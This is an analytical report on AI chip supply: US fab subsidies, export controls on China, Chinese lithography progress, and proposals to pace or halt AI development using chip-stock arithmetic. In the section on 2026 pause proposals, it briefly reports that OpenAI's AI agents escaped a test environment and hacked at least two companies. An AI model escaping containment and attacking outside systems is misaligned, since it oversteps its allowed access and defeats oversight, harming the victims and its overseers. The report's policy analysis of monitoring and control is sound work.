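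Terafab's first phase will be much smaller. Samsung is spending about $37 billion at Taylor and aims to make 50,000 wafers a month there. At the same cost per wafer of capacity, $16.8 billion would buy about 23,000 wafers a month. A forecast of AI chip supply before 2030 can therefore leave Terafab out and add it later if the test chip arrives on time.

### What a new subsidy could change

A subsidy passed in December 2026 would add almost no advanced wafers by the end of 2028. Even Intel's Fab 62, which has a finished building and is now receiving machines, won't start operating until about the end of 2028. The money might help a company equip an empty cleanroom, but ASML has already sold most of the EUV machines it can make in 2027.

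With a subsidy, a few new sites could produce their first chips within five years. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production. At that pace, a fab announced in early 2027 would start volume production in mid-2031 and still be ramping up at the end of that year. Projects already under way could benefit from a subsidy sooner.

TSMC planned in 2022 to make more than 600,000 wafers a year at its first two Arizona fabs, or about 50,000 a month, and Samsung wants to make another 50,000 a month at Taylor. Together they would equal about 7 percent of the world capacity that SEMI forecast for 2028 at 7 nanometres and below. The CHIPS Act's effect on world supply is smaller than that, because TSMC had begun its first fab before the act passed and the companies might have built some of the other capacity elsewhere. As long as EUV machines are scarce,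 a subsidized fab may also get machines that would otherwise have gone to one in Taiwan or South Korea.

Over ten years, a subsidy could matter much more, because ASML and its suppliers would have time to expand too. Ten additional sites the size of Taylor would add 500,000 wafers a month, more than a third of SEMI's figure for 2028. At $37 billion each, they would cost $370 billion. A 35 percent tax credit on that full amount would cost the government about $130 billion, more than three times the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories.

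Companies would complete those fabs only if they expected to sell the chips. Tesla's contract did more to restart Taylor than the promise of a grant had, which suggests that long-term purchase commitments could make subsidies more effective. Companies have already announced plans that run well into the 2030s. TSMC, for example, has promised another $100 billion for Arizona, including at least four more 2-nanometre fabs (TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026)). But most of that capacity is still only planned, and opening dates can slip a long way, as Intel's have in Ohio.

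Other government decisions can undo a subsidy's effect. On 4 December 2026 it emerged that Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, had dropped a planned $45 billion flash-memory factory in New York State. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 billion NAND factory plan in upstate New York* (2026), the market was slowing, and Solidigm had intended to pay for the factory with sales from its plant in Dalian, China. The US government, which wanted SK Hynix to build more in America, hadn't granted the export licences Solidigm needed to expand in Dalian.

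## China's chip industry under export controls

The licences that Solidigm couldn't get for its Dalian plant are part of the export controls that the United States and its allies have built up since 2019. Some limit China's access to finished AI chips, and others limit its access to chipmaking machines. A decision to sell or withhold Nvidia chips can change China's supply of AI computing within a year. A ban on selling China more chipmaking machines would do little before about 2030, because Chinese fabs already own roughly 340 immersion DUV machines, and Huawei's planned output of AI chips for 2026 seems to need only a small fraction of them.

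### Bans on chips and bans on machines

A ban on finished chips limits AI developers as soon as deliveries stop. They keep the chips they have but can't add more unless they find another supplier, and the effect on their new models appears perhaps a year later.

A ban on machines leaves existing fabs running and removes only the wafers that new production lines would have made. Chipmakers wait a long time for machines and then have to ramp up the fab, so a ban imposed in early 2027 would mostly reduce output from about 2030 on.

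A ban on servicing could work faster. Immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this at the customer's fab, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The institute, a Washington think tank, is campaigning for stricter controls. The effect of a servicing ban would depend on how well Chinese engineers can maintain the machines themselves.

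These bans also create customers for Chinese suppliers. Developers who can't buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei, and chipmakers who can't buy from ASML have a reason to test Chinese machines.

### The main measures since 2019

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks exports of EUV machines to China, under US pressure |
| September 2020 | United States | Cuts Huawei off from TSMC |
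| October 2022 | United States | Restricts advanced chips, chip-design software and chipmaking machines |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion DUV machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Extends the requirement to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Bans exports of advanced HBM to all of China |
| December 2025 | United States | Agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 |
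| November 2026 | United States | Restricts AI chips for five more countries and remote use by Chinese companies |

Chinese firms could still buy huge amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until the HBM ban closed this gap in the export controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

The Dutch government bars ASML from sending its better immersion machines to China, but it can approve exports of the NXT:1980i case by case. It hasn't published the criteria it uses.

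The November 2026 rule deals with chips outside China. *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026), an article on a German investor site, summarizes it from law firms' accounts. Exporters now need a licence to send certain AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), or about 750 H100s. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

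Congress is considering a much stricter law, the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026. It would ban selling or servicing immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month (Tom's Hardware, 2026), but Congress hadn't passed it by October.

### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

The NXT:1980i can print features as small as about 38 nanometres in one exposure. To make finer patterns, a fab uses multi-patterning, which splits one layer between two or more masks. With two masks, the fab prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps.

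The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip and says about a dozen critical layers need two to four DUV exposures each. Exposing twelve layers twice would raise the total from 80 to 92, and exposing them four times would raise it to 116. The institute estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

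The extra exposures also lower the yield. If each exposure ruined 1 percent of the dies, 89 percent would be intact after 12 exposures and 70 percent after 36.

Still, immersion DUV can produce 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale. TSMC started making them this way in 2018, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022. SMIC's poor yields therefore can't be due to DUV alone. SMIC has less experience than TSMC, and export controls also limit its access to advanced etching, deposition and measuring machines.

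SMIC is trying to extend the method to 5 nanometres. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that this process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that its yield, the share of chips that work, is as low as 20 percent. If the extra cost applies to each wafer and TSMC's yield is 80 percent, a working chip from SMIC would cost nearly six times as much. A company with no other supplier might pay that price, especially with government support, but SMIC would need four times as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number of working chips.

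### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend AI accelerators in 2025, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Most used dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, and more of them have to come from SMIC as the stockpile of TSMC dies runs out. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million would be enough for about 800,000 of these chips.

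SMIC doesn't publish its output of 7-nanometre wafers, but we can roughly estimate it from Huawei's target. TSMC gets about 28 H100s from a wafer. If Huawei's dies are about as large and SMIC gets half as many working ones per wafer, it would need about 9,500 wafers a month to make 1.6 million dies in a year. If it gets a quarter as many, it would need about 19,000. SMIC also makes phone processors for Huawei, so its total 7-nanometre output must be higher.

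China has far more lithography machines than Huawei needs to meet its 2026 chip target. The Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, estimated in September 2026 that Chinese-owned fabs had imported 343 immersion DUV machines from ASML since 2012. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines and 28 were more advanced, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026). CTS thinks one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C chips a year in a fab that has all the other equipment it needs. At that rate, eight machines would be enough for Huawei's target, or 40 if CTS's estimate is five times too high.

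The CTS figures need some caution. They come from two former US officials who want a complete ban on immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026) finds the total plausible but questions some of the other estimates. It is also unclear how many of the machines still run. But Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading the stages, optics and sensors of older machines through unofficial channels, so a simple count may understate what the machines can do.

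Most of the 343 machines make memory and less advanced chips. Chinese fabs could switch some of them to AI chips, but only where they also have the other equipment and the experience needed to get a usable yield. Huawei's output in 2026 therefore probably depends more on that equipment and experience, and on memory, than on lithography.

Memory may be the tightest limit. CTS says the NXT:1980i can help make HBM2 and HBM2e, which are several years older than the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin. Reliable figures for Chinese HBM output are scarce, so it's hard to tell how many accelerators China could equip with domestic memory. Packaging capacity also has to expand.

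Overall, the American Enterprise Institute puts China's production at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

### Why ASML still sells to China

China bought many of its DUV machines after governments announced plans to restrict them. Its share of ASML's immersion shipments was 26 percent in 2022 and between 60 and 70 percent from early 2024 to early 2026. CTS estimates that Chinese fabs imported about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. ASML says some of the 2024 deliveries were older orders that supply problems had delayed. Even so, slow negotiations between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands gave Chinese chipmakers about two years to stock up.

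| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% |
| 2025 | 33% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% |

ASML had expected much lower Chinese demand in 2026. China's share of its sales fell, but ASML's sales there more than doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* (2026). ASML now expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, or roughly €9 billion. Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects fab construction in China to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

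### Chinese DUV machines

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion DUV machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), the company is Shanghai Aishengna and it plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year.

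TrendForce reports that the first customers are SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong. Most parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan. Delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production.

Two other companies are working on similar machines. SMIC has tested one from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. The machine reportedly uses Zeiss lenses, which may have come from the second-hand market, since Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce also reports that SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, said in 2026 that its own 28-nanometre machine was in the last stage of customer tests. An SMEE shareholder had already announced a finished 28-nanometre machine in December 2023, but quickly deleted the post.

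A machine designed for 28-nanometre chips can't necessarily make 7-nanometre chips in volume, because repeated exposures require much better alignment. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate how long that step might take. It describes Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as comparable to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to build a machine suitable for 7 nanometres, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production three years after that. With the same delays, China would reach large-scale use of such machines between 2033 and 2036.

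The group's other method was to measure how long the whole industry took to go from its first efforts to commercial production, then add that time to various starting dates for China.

| Method | DUV for 7-nanometre chips | EUV for 5-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's progress from a comparable machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| Development time of the whole industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |

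These dates are starting points, and China could beat them. Its engineers, some of them former ASML employees, know which of ASML's approaches worked and can take apart imported machines. The state investment fund for chips is looking to invest $48 billion in its current phase, including in lithography. But China's suppliers are weak in some areas. For example, they make less than 1 percent of the photoresists for the two main types of DUV light. One missing component can also hold up a whole machine.

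AI Futures Project published the forecast before the July news, but that news shouldn't change it much. The group already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming to mass-produce 28-nanometre machines as early as 2027. The longest step in its forecast is getting from that machine to one that reliably makes 7-nanometre chips.

In March 2026, Patel was more optimistic about Chinese DUV. He was sure that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 and thought it might make around 100 a year by then, though he called that figure "a shot in the dark". Going from 20 machines in 2027 to 100 in 2030 would take growth of about 70 percent a year. His forecast and AI Futures Project's can both be right, since he didn't say the machines would be good enough for 7-nanometre chips.

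### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government-run project in Shenzhen, with extensive involvement from Huawei, had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers led the work, using parts from older ASML machines and from second-hand markets. The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. According to Reuters, the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

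Making working chips is a long way from mass-producing them. Patel says ASML had EUV working to some extent in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to make the machines accurate and reliable enough for fabs. He expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be able to make many. If China then took as long as ASML, mass production would begin between 2035 and 2037. AI Futures Project counts ten years from ASML's first full prototype in 2010 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. The same gap would put China's mass production at about 2040.

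Some reports are much more dramatic. In *Chip Wars Update*, kdwalmsley cites unnamed analysts who expect Chinese mass production around 2030. The same article says a company showed an EUV machine with 90 percent Chinese parts at an exhibition in Shanghai. Segye Ilbo describes what appears to be the same exhibit as a prototype light source, which is only one part of a machine. Reframed's *China's secret EUV machine isn't just a prototype* reports that a Chinese light source produces about 100 watts, compared with 600 for ASML's. A source with a sixth of the power needs about six times as long for each exposure.

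In mid-2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML whether one of its EUV machines had reached China, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. ASML denied shipping any, and the Commerce Department didn't say whether it had evidence. Chinese engineers would learn from a single machine, but it couldn't keep making chips for long without spare parts and service.

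### Do short timelines favour the United States?

In his interview with Patel, Dwarkesh Patel summed up a common argument that the United States wins if advanced AI arrives soon and China wins if it takes a long time. The argument depends on several assumptions.

One assumption behind the export controls is that the country with more computing will have better AI or be able to use more of it. So far, Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones with much less computing. Dylan Patel thinks this is partly because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. He expects distillation to get harder as American companies hide their models' reasoning and sell finished work instead.

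Controls also have to keep Chinese companies from getting foreign computing in other ways, such as renting it abroad. The November 2026 rule addresses this, but it's too new to judge.

An early lead might last if AI speeds up AI research, or if revenue from AI pays for more chips. Patel stresses revenue and says Chinese developers are adding computing much more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic, so he thinks the United States could win even without artificial general intelligence. But if AI earns less than investors hope, American companies will have overspent, while China may have used the time to build a complete chip industry of its own.

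Long timelines favour China only if its chip output grows much faster than everyone else's. The table starts from the American Enterprise Institute's estimate of 1 to 2 percent in 2026. A relative growth rate of 1.5 means, for example, that Chinese output triples in a year when output elsewhere doubles.

| China's growth relative to the US-led industry | Years to equal output | Date |
|---|---|---|
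| 2 | 6–7 | 2032–2033 |
| 1.5 | 10–11 | 2036–2037 |
| 1.25 | 18–21 | 2044–2047 |

Rapid relative growth is easier from such a small base, and will get easier if growth elsewhere slows once AI companies have taken over most of the wafers now used for phones and PCs. If AI computing made outside China grows 2.5-fold a year, China needs 3.75-fold growth to reach a relative rate of 1.5. If growth elsewhere falls to 1.7-fold, China needs about 2.6-fold. But it would have to sustain this for a decade, probably without EUV in volume for most of that time, so "long timelines" in this argument has to mean at least the mid-2030s. Before then, the evidence suggests the United States will have the advantage in computing, though not necessarily in how well it uses it.

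### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Supporters of controls can point to the gap in chip production. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips came four to five years after TSMC's. In 2026, 7 nanometres was still SMIC's most advanced process with usable yields, according to AI Futures Project, while TSMC was selling 2-nanometre chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without controls, SMIC would probably have become a larger maker of advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC. This claim can't be tested directly, but SMIC could have bought EUV machines, and Chinese subsidies have built large industries in other sectors.

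Critics say the controls have given China a motive to replace foreign suppliers. ITIF (2025), an American technology-policy institute, argues that chip controls give Huawei a market that Nvidia would otherwise have served. ASML, which has billions of euros in yearly sales to protect, makes a similar argument about machines. Fouquet thinks Chinese customers have little reason to develop substitutes as long as they can buy from ASML, and chief financial officer Roger Dassen says the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development.

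The history of Chinese lithography gives some support to their claim. SMEE was founded in 2002, and China made EUV a national goal in 2015, so the government wanted its own machines well before the controls. But SMEE sold almost no machines for the demanding steps of chip production, because fabs could buy better ones from ASML. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its fab. Once controls tightened, SMIC began testing Chinese lithography machines, and Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines saw their sales jump. The controls therefore created customers for Chinese machines, and a machine maker needs customers' fabs to find and fix faults in its machines.

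Export controls can still work even if China develops its own machines faster. If imports would otherwise have continued at 89 machines a year, a complete ban from 2027 would deprive China of about 360 machines by the end of 2030. If domestic output grew at a constant percentage rate from 20 in 2027 to Patel's 100 in 2030, Chinese companies would make about 210 machines by then. These would replace about 60 percent of the lost imports by number but much less of their capability, since many might be unsuitable for 7-nanometre chips. After 2030 the ban would lose its effect as Chinese machines improved.

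### H200 sales and machine controls over different horizons

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. If Nvidia sold China 1 million H200s in a year, China's supply of new accelerators would more than double, from 0.8 million to 1.8 million, even if each of Huawei's 800,000 Ascend chips were as good as an H200. Those H200s would be about 3 percent of the 33 million H100-equivalents that buyers worldwide may add in 2026, so while chips are scarce, the sales would only slightly reduce the supply for other buyers.

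| When AI capability matters most | Selling H200s to China | Banning new DUV machines | Banning DUV servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | Large gain for China | Almost no effect | Could cut output if machines fail |
| 2030 to 2032 | Some gain, but Huawei loses customers | Begins to limit new fabs | Depends on Chinese repair skills |
| 2035 or later | Few of the chips still in use; Huawei may have grown more slowly | Depends on whether Chinese machines are good enough | Small if China can make its own parts |

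Someone who expects decisive AI advances by 2027 should oppose H200 sales and needn't care much about new chipmaking machines. Over a longer period, the chips themselves matter less than how selling them affects Huawei, which learns from each generation of chips it sells. H200 sales could slow Huawei down by taking some of its customers, but only if the Chinese government doesn't restrict imports to protect it.

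ITIF opposes broad chip controls but wants to keep the controls on advanced chipmaking machines. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* judges the controls mainly by whether transformative AI is two to three years away or a decade or more. ITIF's position makes the most sense if transformative AI arrives between roughly 2030 and 2035, when today's chips will be old but China may still lack good lithography machines of its own. Its weakness is that it would give China more computing power over the next few years, when that power would be most valuable if transformative AI arrives soon.

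For the same reason, a government that doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive can't choose its controls by their long-term effect alone. If it withholds H200s, it will have lost sales and strengthened Huawei should advanced AI take until 2040, but if it sells them, it can't take them back should advanced AI arrive in 2028. Controls on chipmaking machines carry a similar risk with a longer delay, because by the time a shortage of machines is visible in China's chip output, Chinese fabs may already have bought enough for several more years.

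## Proposals to slow AI, and the chips already on order

The United States uses export controls to slow AI in China. In 2026 many people at AI companies began asking for ways to slow it everywhere, including at their own firms. Their proposals mostly concern how fast companies develop new models, not chip production. A fab takes three to five years to build and ramp up, so chips from earlier investment would keep arriving throughout a pause of one or two years. Developers could end the pause with several times as much computing power as they had at the start. A few researchers have proposed stopping chip production too, as part of a much longer halt.

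### What the 2026 proposals ask for

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI in case they are needed, but the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Its full text, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, mentions neither chips nor fabs.

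Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly without halting training. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used the time to make AI systems behave as intended. He proposes first placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

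His essay discusses chips mainly as something to keep from China. He supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment there, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* counts three paragraphs on chips. Neither article describes a proposal to limit how many chips the world makes.

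In November, Amodei (2026) again supported export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He also backed three chip bills, including the MATCH Act, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Other proposals also focus on the models. A September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asks AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when companies develop AIs above a given level of capability. Under such a rule, the number of chips could keep growing.

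### How many chips would arrive during a pause

The delays Anthropic has accepted so far last only weeks. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and it is postponing pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The table shows how much buyers worldwide would add to their computing capacity during each delay, at the estimated 2026 rate of about 33 million H100-equivalents a year.

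| Delay | Length | H100-equivalents added meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model | 14 days | 1.3 million |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least 6 weeks | At least 3.8 million |
| Wait that Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days | 5.4 to 8.1 million |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | 33 to 66 million |

The stock of chips keeps growing even when production is flat, and its percentage growth depends on how fast output grew before. Suppose yearly output has doubled every year and reached 100 units in the latest year. Earlier years added 50, 25 and so on, for a total stock of about 200. If output then stays at 100 a year, the stock grows by 50 percent in the first year, to about 300, and by 33 percent in the second, to about 400, ignoring chips that are retired.

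If output has grown *g*-fold every year, the general rule is:

> stock = latest year's output × *g* / (*g* − 1)

The faster production has grown, the smaller the stock is relative to the latest year's output, so a year of flat production adds a larger percentage to it. At 2.5-fold annual growth, Epoch AI's estimate for recent years, the stock is 1.67 times the latest year's output and grows by 60 percent in the first year of flat production.

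The next table applies this to a two-year pause from January 2027. It starts from the 53 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2026.

| Chip output during the pause | Stock at end of 2027, millions | Stock at end of 2028, millions | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 53 | 53 | None |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 86 | 119 | 2.2-fold |
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 136 | 342 | 6.4-fold |

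If orders held up, the result would probably fall between the last two rows. TSMC plans to open new 3-nanometre fabs in 2027 and 2028, and ASML has already sold most of the EUV machines it can make in 2027, so output should rise. But AI chips already take more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, which makes two more years of 2.5-fold growth difficult. Starting or cancelling a fab on the first day of the pause would hardly change these totals, because the fab would have made few or no chips by the end of 2028.

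### The hardware overhang argument

Some opponents of a pause worry about a hardware overhang, a surplus of computing that developers have but can't use for training while the pause lasts. Once the pause ended, developers could train a much larger model straight away. The hours a chip sits idle can't be saved for later, so the overhang consists of the extra chips, plus any that developers can redirect from serving users to training.

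The possible size of the jump depends on the share of the world's chips that one developer uses for a single training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest runs used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The table compares the last big run before a two-year pause with the first one after it, assuming both take the same length of time.

| Share of the world's chips used | If chip output stays flat | If chip output grows 2.5-fold a year |
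|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 2.2 times as large | 6.4 times |
| 10 percent | 9 times | 26 times |
| 26 percent | 23 times | 67 times |

Without a pause, training runs growing fivefold a year would become 25 times as large in two years. For a developer to catch up with that trend in one step after a pause, the world's supply of chips would have to grow rapidly, and the developer would need at least 10 percent of it. That share is plausible, because OpenAI already had 10 to 15 percent of the computing in operation at the end of 2025, although it used only part of this for training.

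Developers might also have better algorithms by then. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. If that pace continued, two years of research would make the same computing about 12 times as effective.

Such a jump would be dangerous because developers would have less chance to learn from intermediate models. They would normally train and release several models on the way to a 25-fold increase, and find some new faults in each. After a pause, they could skip those models.

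This argument is strongest against a complete pause in training that ends all at once. Amodei's version lets training continue, so researchers would still see intermediate models. A government could also lift a limit in stages, for example by letting the largest run grow at most threefold a year. Companies with expensive chips they couldn't fully use would then have a strong reason to lobby against the limit.

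### Cancelled orders, existing users and safety research

Chips might stop arriving if companies that can't train new models cancel their orders. Chip designers could cut orders fairly quickly, because TSMC makes the logic dies only about 16 weeks before a chip ships. But many buyers have paid deposits or signed contracts that oblige them to pay anyway. A commentary in Fortune (2025) urged the industry to find uses for its chips outside AI to manage the risk of a slowdown.

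Chipmakers might also stop building fabs, as Samsung and Intel did when they lacked customers. That would reduce output mostly from about 2029 on, when a two-year pause would already be over. Fabs already in operation would probably keep running.

Demand from existing users would make cancellations less likely. OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users in 2025, and rising rental prices suggest that customers wanted more than they could get. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, claims that even AI frozen at today's capabilities would change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. If so, companies would have good reasons to keep buying and using chips during a pause.

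Chips that serve users are harder to use for a sudden jump, because the developer would lose revenue and customers by reassigning them. A company in a race could still accept that loss for a few months, and reassigning chips would be much quicker than waiting for new ones. So if existing users keep demand high, the overhang is larger but developers are less free to use it.

The case for a pause despite the overhang depends on what researchers do with the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways. Studying them to learn about advanced AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models, however, show many of the problems that safety researchers want to solve.

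AI also makes safety researchers faster. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think slowing AI down was pointless but now believes six extra months might be decisive, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers he knows so much faster. More chips could also help safety research, since its experiments need computing power.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of losing control of AI, argues in the same article that human security measures would be futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, one or two years of extra work on security would do little good, and the larger stock of chips at the end would make matters worse. Amodei's case depends on safety research advancing enough in that time to outweigh the danger of a faster restart, and nobody has measured either effect.

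### What a longer halt would ask of chipmakers

Some researchers at MIRI want governments to be ready to stop dangerous AI development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. They also grade how ready the technology is for each measure a government might use. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means significant work remains, and "low" means there is no working prototype.

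| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watch for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Restrict EUV machines, wafers and other supplies | Medium |
| Watch and inspect existing fabs | Medium |
| Shut down fabs in a way others can verify | High |
| Check that new chips contain built-in controls on their use | Low |

Another proposal would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. A version reposted by Daily AI News in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* describes TSMC as really the only manufacturer of these chips. That is an exaggeration, because Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC also make advanced chips. Barnett and colleagues count dozens of highly advanced fabs.

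AI chip production is unusually easy to control, because most of it depends on TSMC, three memory makers and ASML. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States could together stop most of the supply. China would have to join them, because SMIC can make AI chips without EUV machines. Otherwise China would become the only source of new AI chips, although its output is small now.

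Fabs are also hard to hide. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's proposed limit on AI self-improvement with the SALT agreements, which capped numbers of missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. A fab is a huge building, and satellite images and electricity use can show whether it has shut down.

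They can't show what a working fab makes. Advanced fabs also produce chips for phones and PCs, so a halt that spared those products would need inspectors to check designs or count chips. Without inspectors, a fab could switch lines to AI chips within months.

### Why a production halt is slow to work and slow to undo

Banning new machines would take the longest to have an effect. At Patel's rates, making 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year takes only about a fifth of the EUV machines that chipmakers will have at the end of 2026. If ASML stopped shipping machines, chipmakers could still raise AI output up to fivefold by making fewer other products, as long as they had enough memory and packaging. A ban on new fabs would also leave them free to switch existing capacity to AI chips.

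Shutting fabs would work much faster. Shipments of new AI chips would stop within months, once chipmakers had packaged the dies they had already made. But the chips already in data centres would remain. A training run of 2e29 FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would take six months on about 16 million H100-equivalents, or 30 percent of the estimated stock at the end of 2026. In early 2025, when the world had about 10 million, the same run would have occupied all of them for over nine months.

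Barnett and colleagues accept that the moratorium's effect depends on how soon governments impose it. They also say that controls on existing chips and on research into algorithms may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. That claim is harder to believe now because the stock of chips has grown since they wrote.

Better algorithms are another reason for doubt. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, five years of progress would take about eleven years. The delay could be longer, because old chips eventually fail and researchers need computing to test new algorithms. But a delay of several decades would probably require limits on research or on existing chips as well.

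The AI Futures Project prefers to monitor data centres. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that delays superintelligence to 2040. The summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says about 99 percent of AI computing sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Monitoring can start to limit training while fabs keep running, but it has to keep working as the stock of chips grows. The project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

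Recovering from a production halt would also take years. If governments had blocked construction, companies would first have to build and ramp up new fabs. Idle fabs could restart sooner, but their owners might have lost skilled workers and suppliers. The memory makers, which stopped building fabs in 2023, were still short of cleanroom space three years later. This slow recovery is a drawback for Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to reverse a halt once AI is safe.

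The same delay would make it harder to break an agreement. A country that secretly decided to expand its chip production would first have to build a fab and fill it with machines, giving other countries years to notice and respond. But it could switch its existing chips to a forbidden training run with much less warning.
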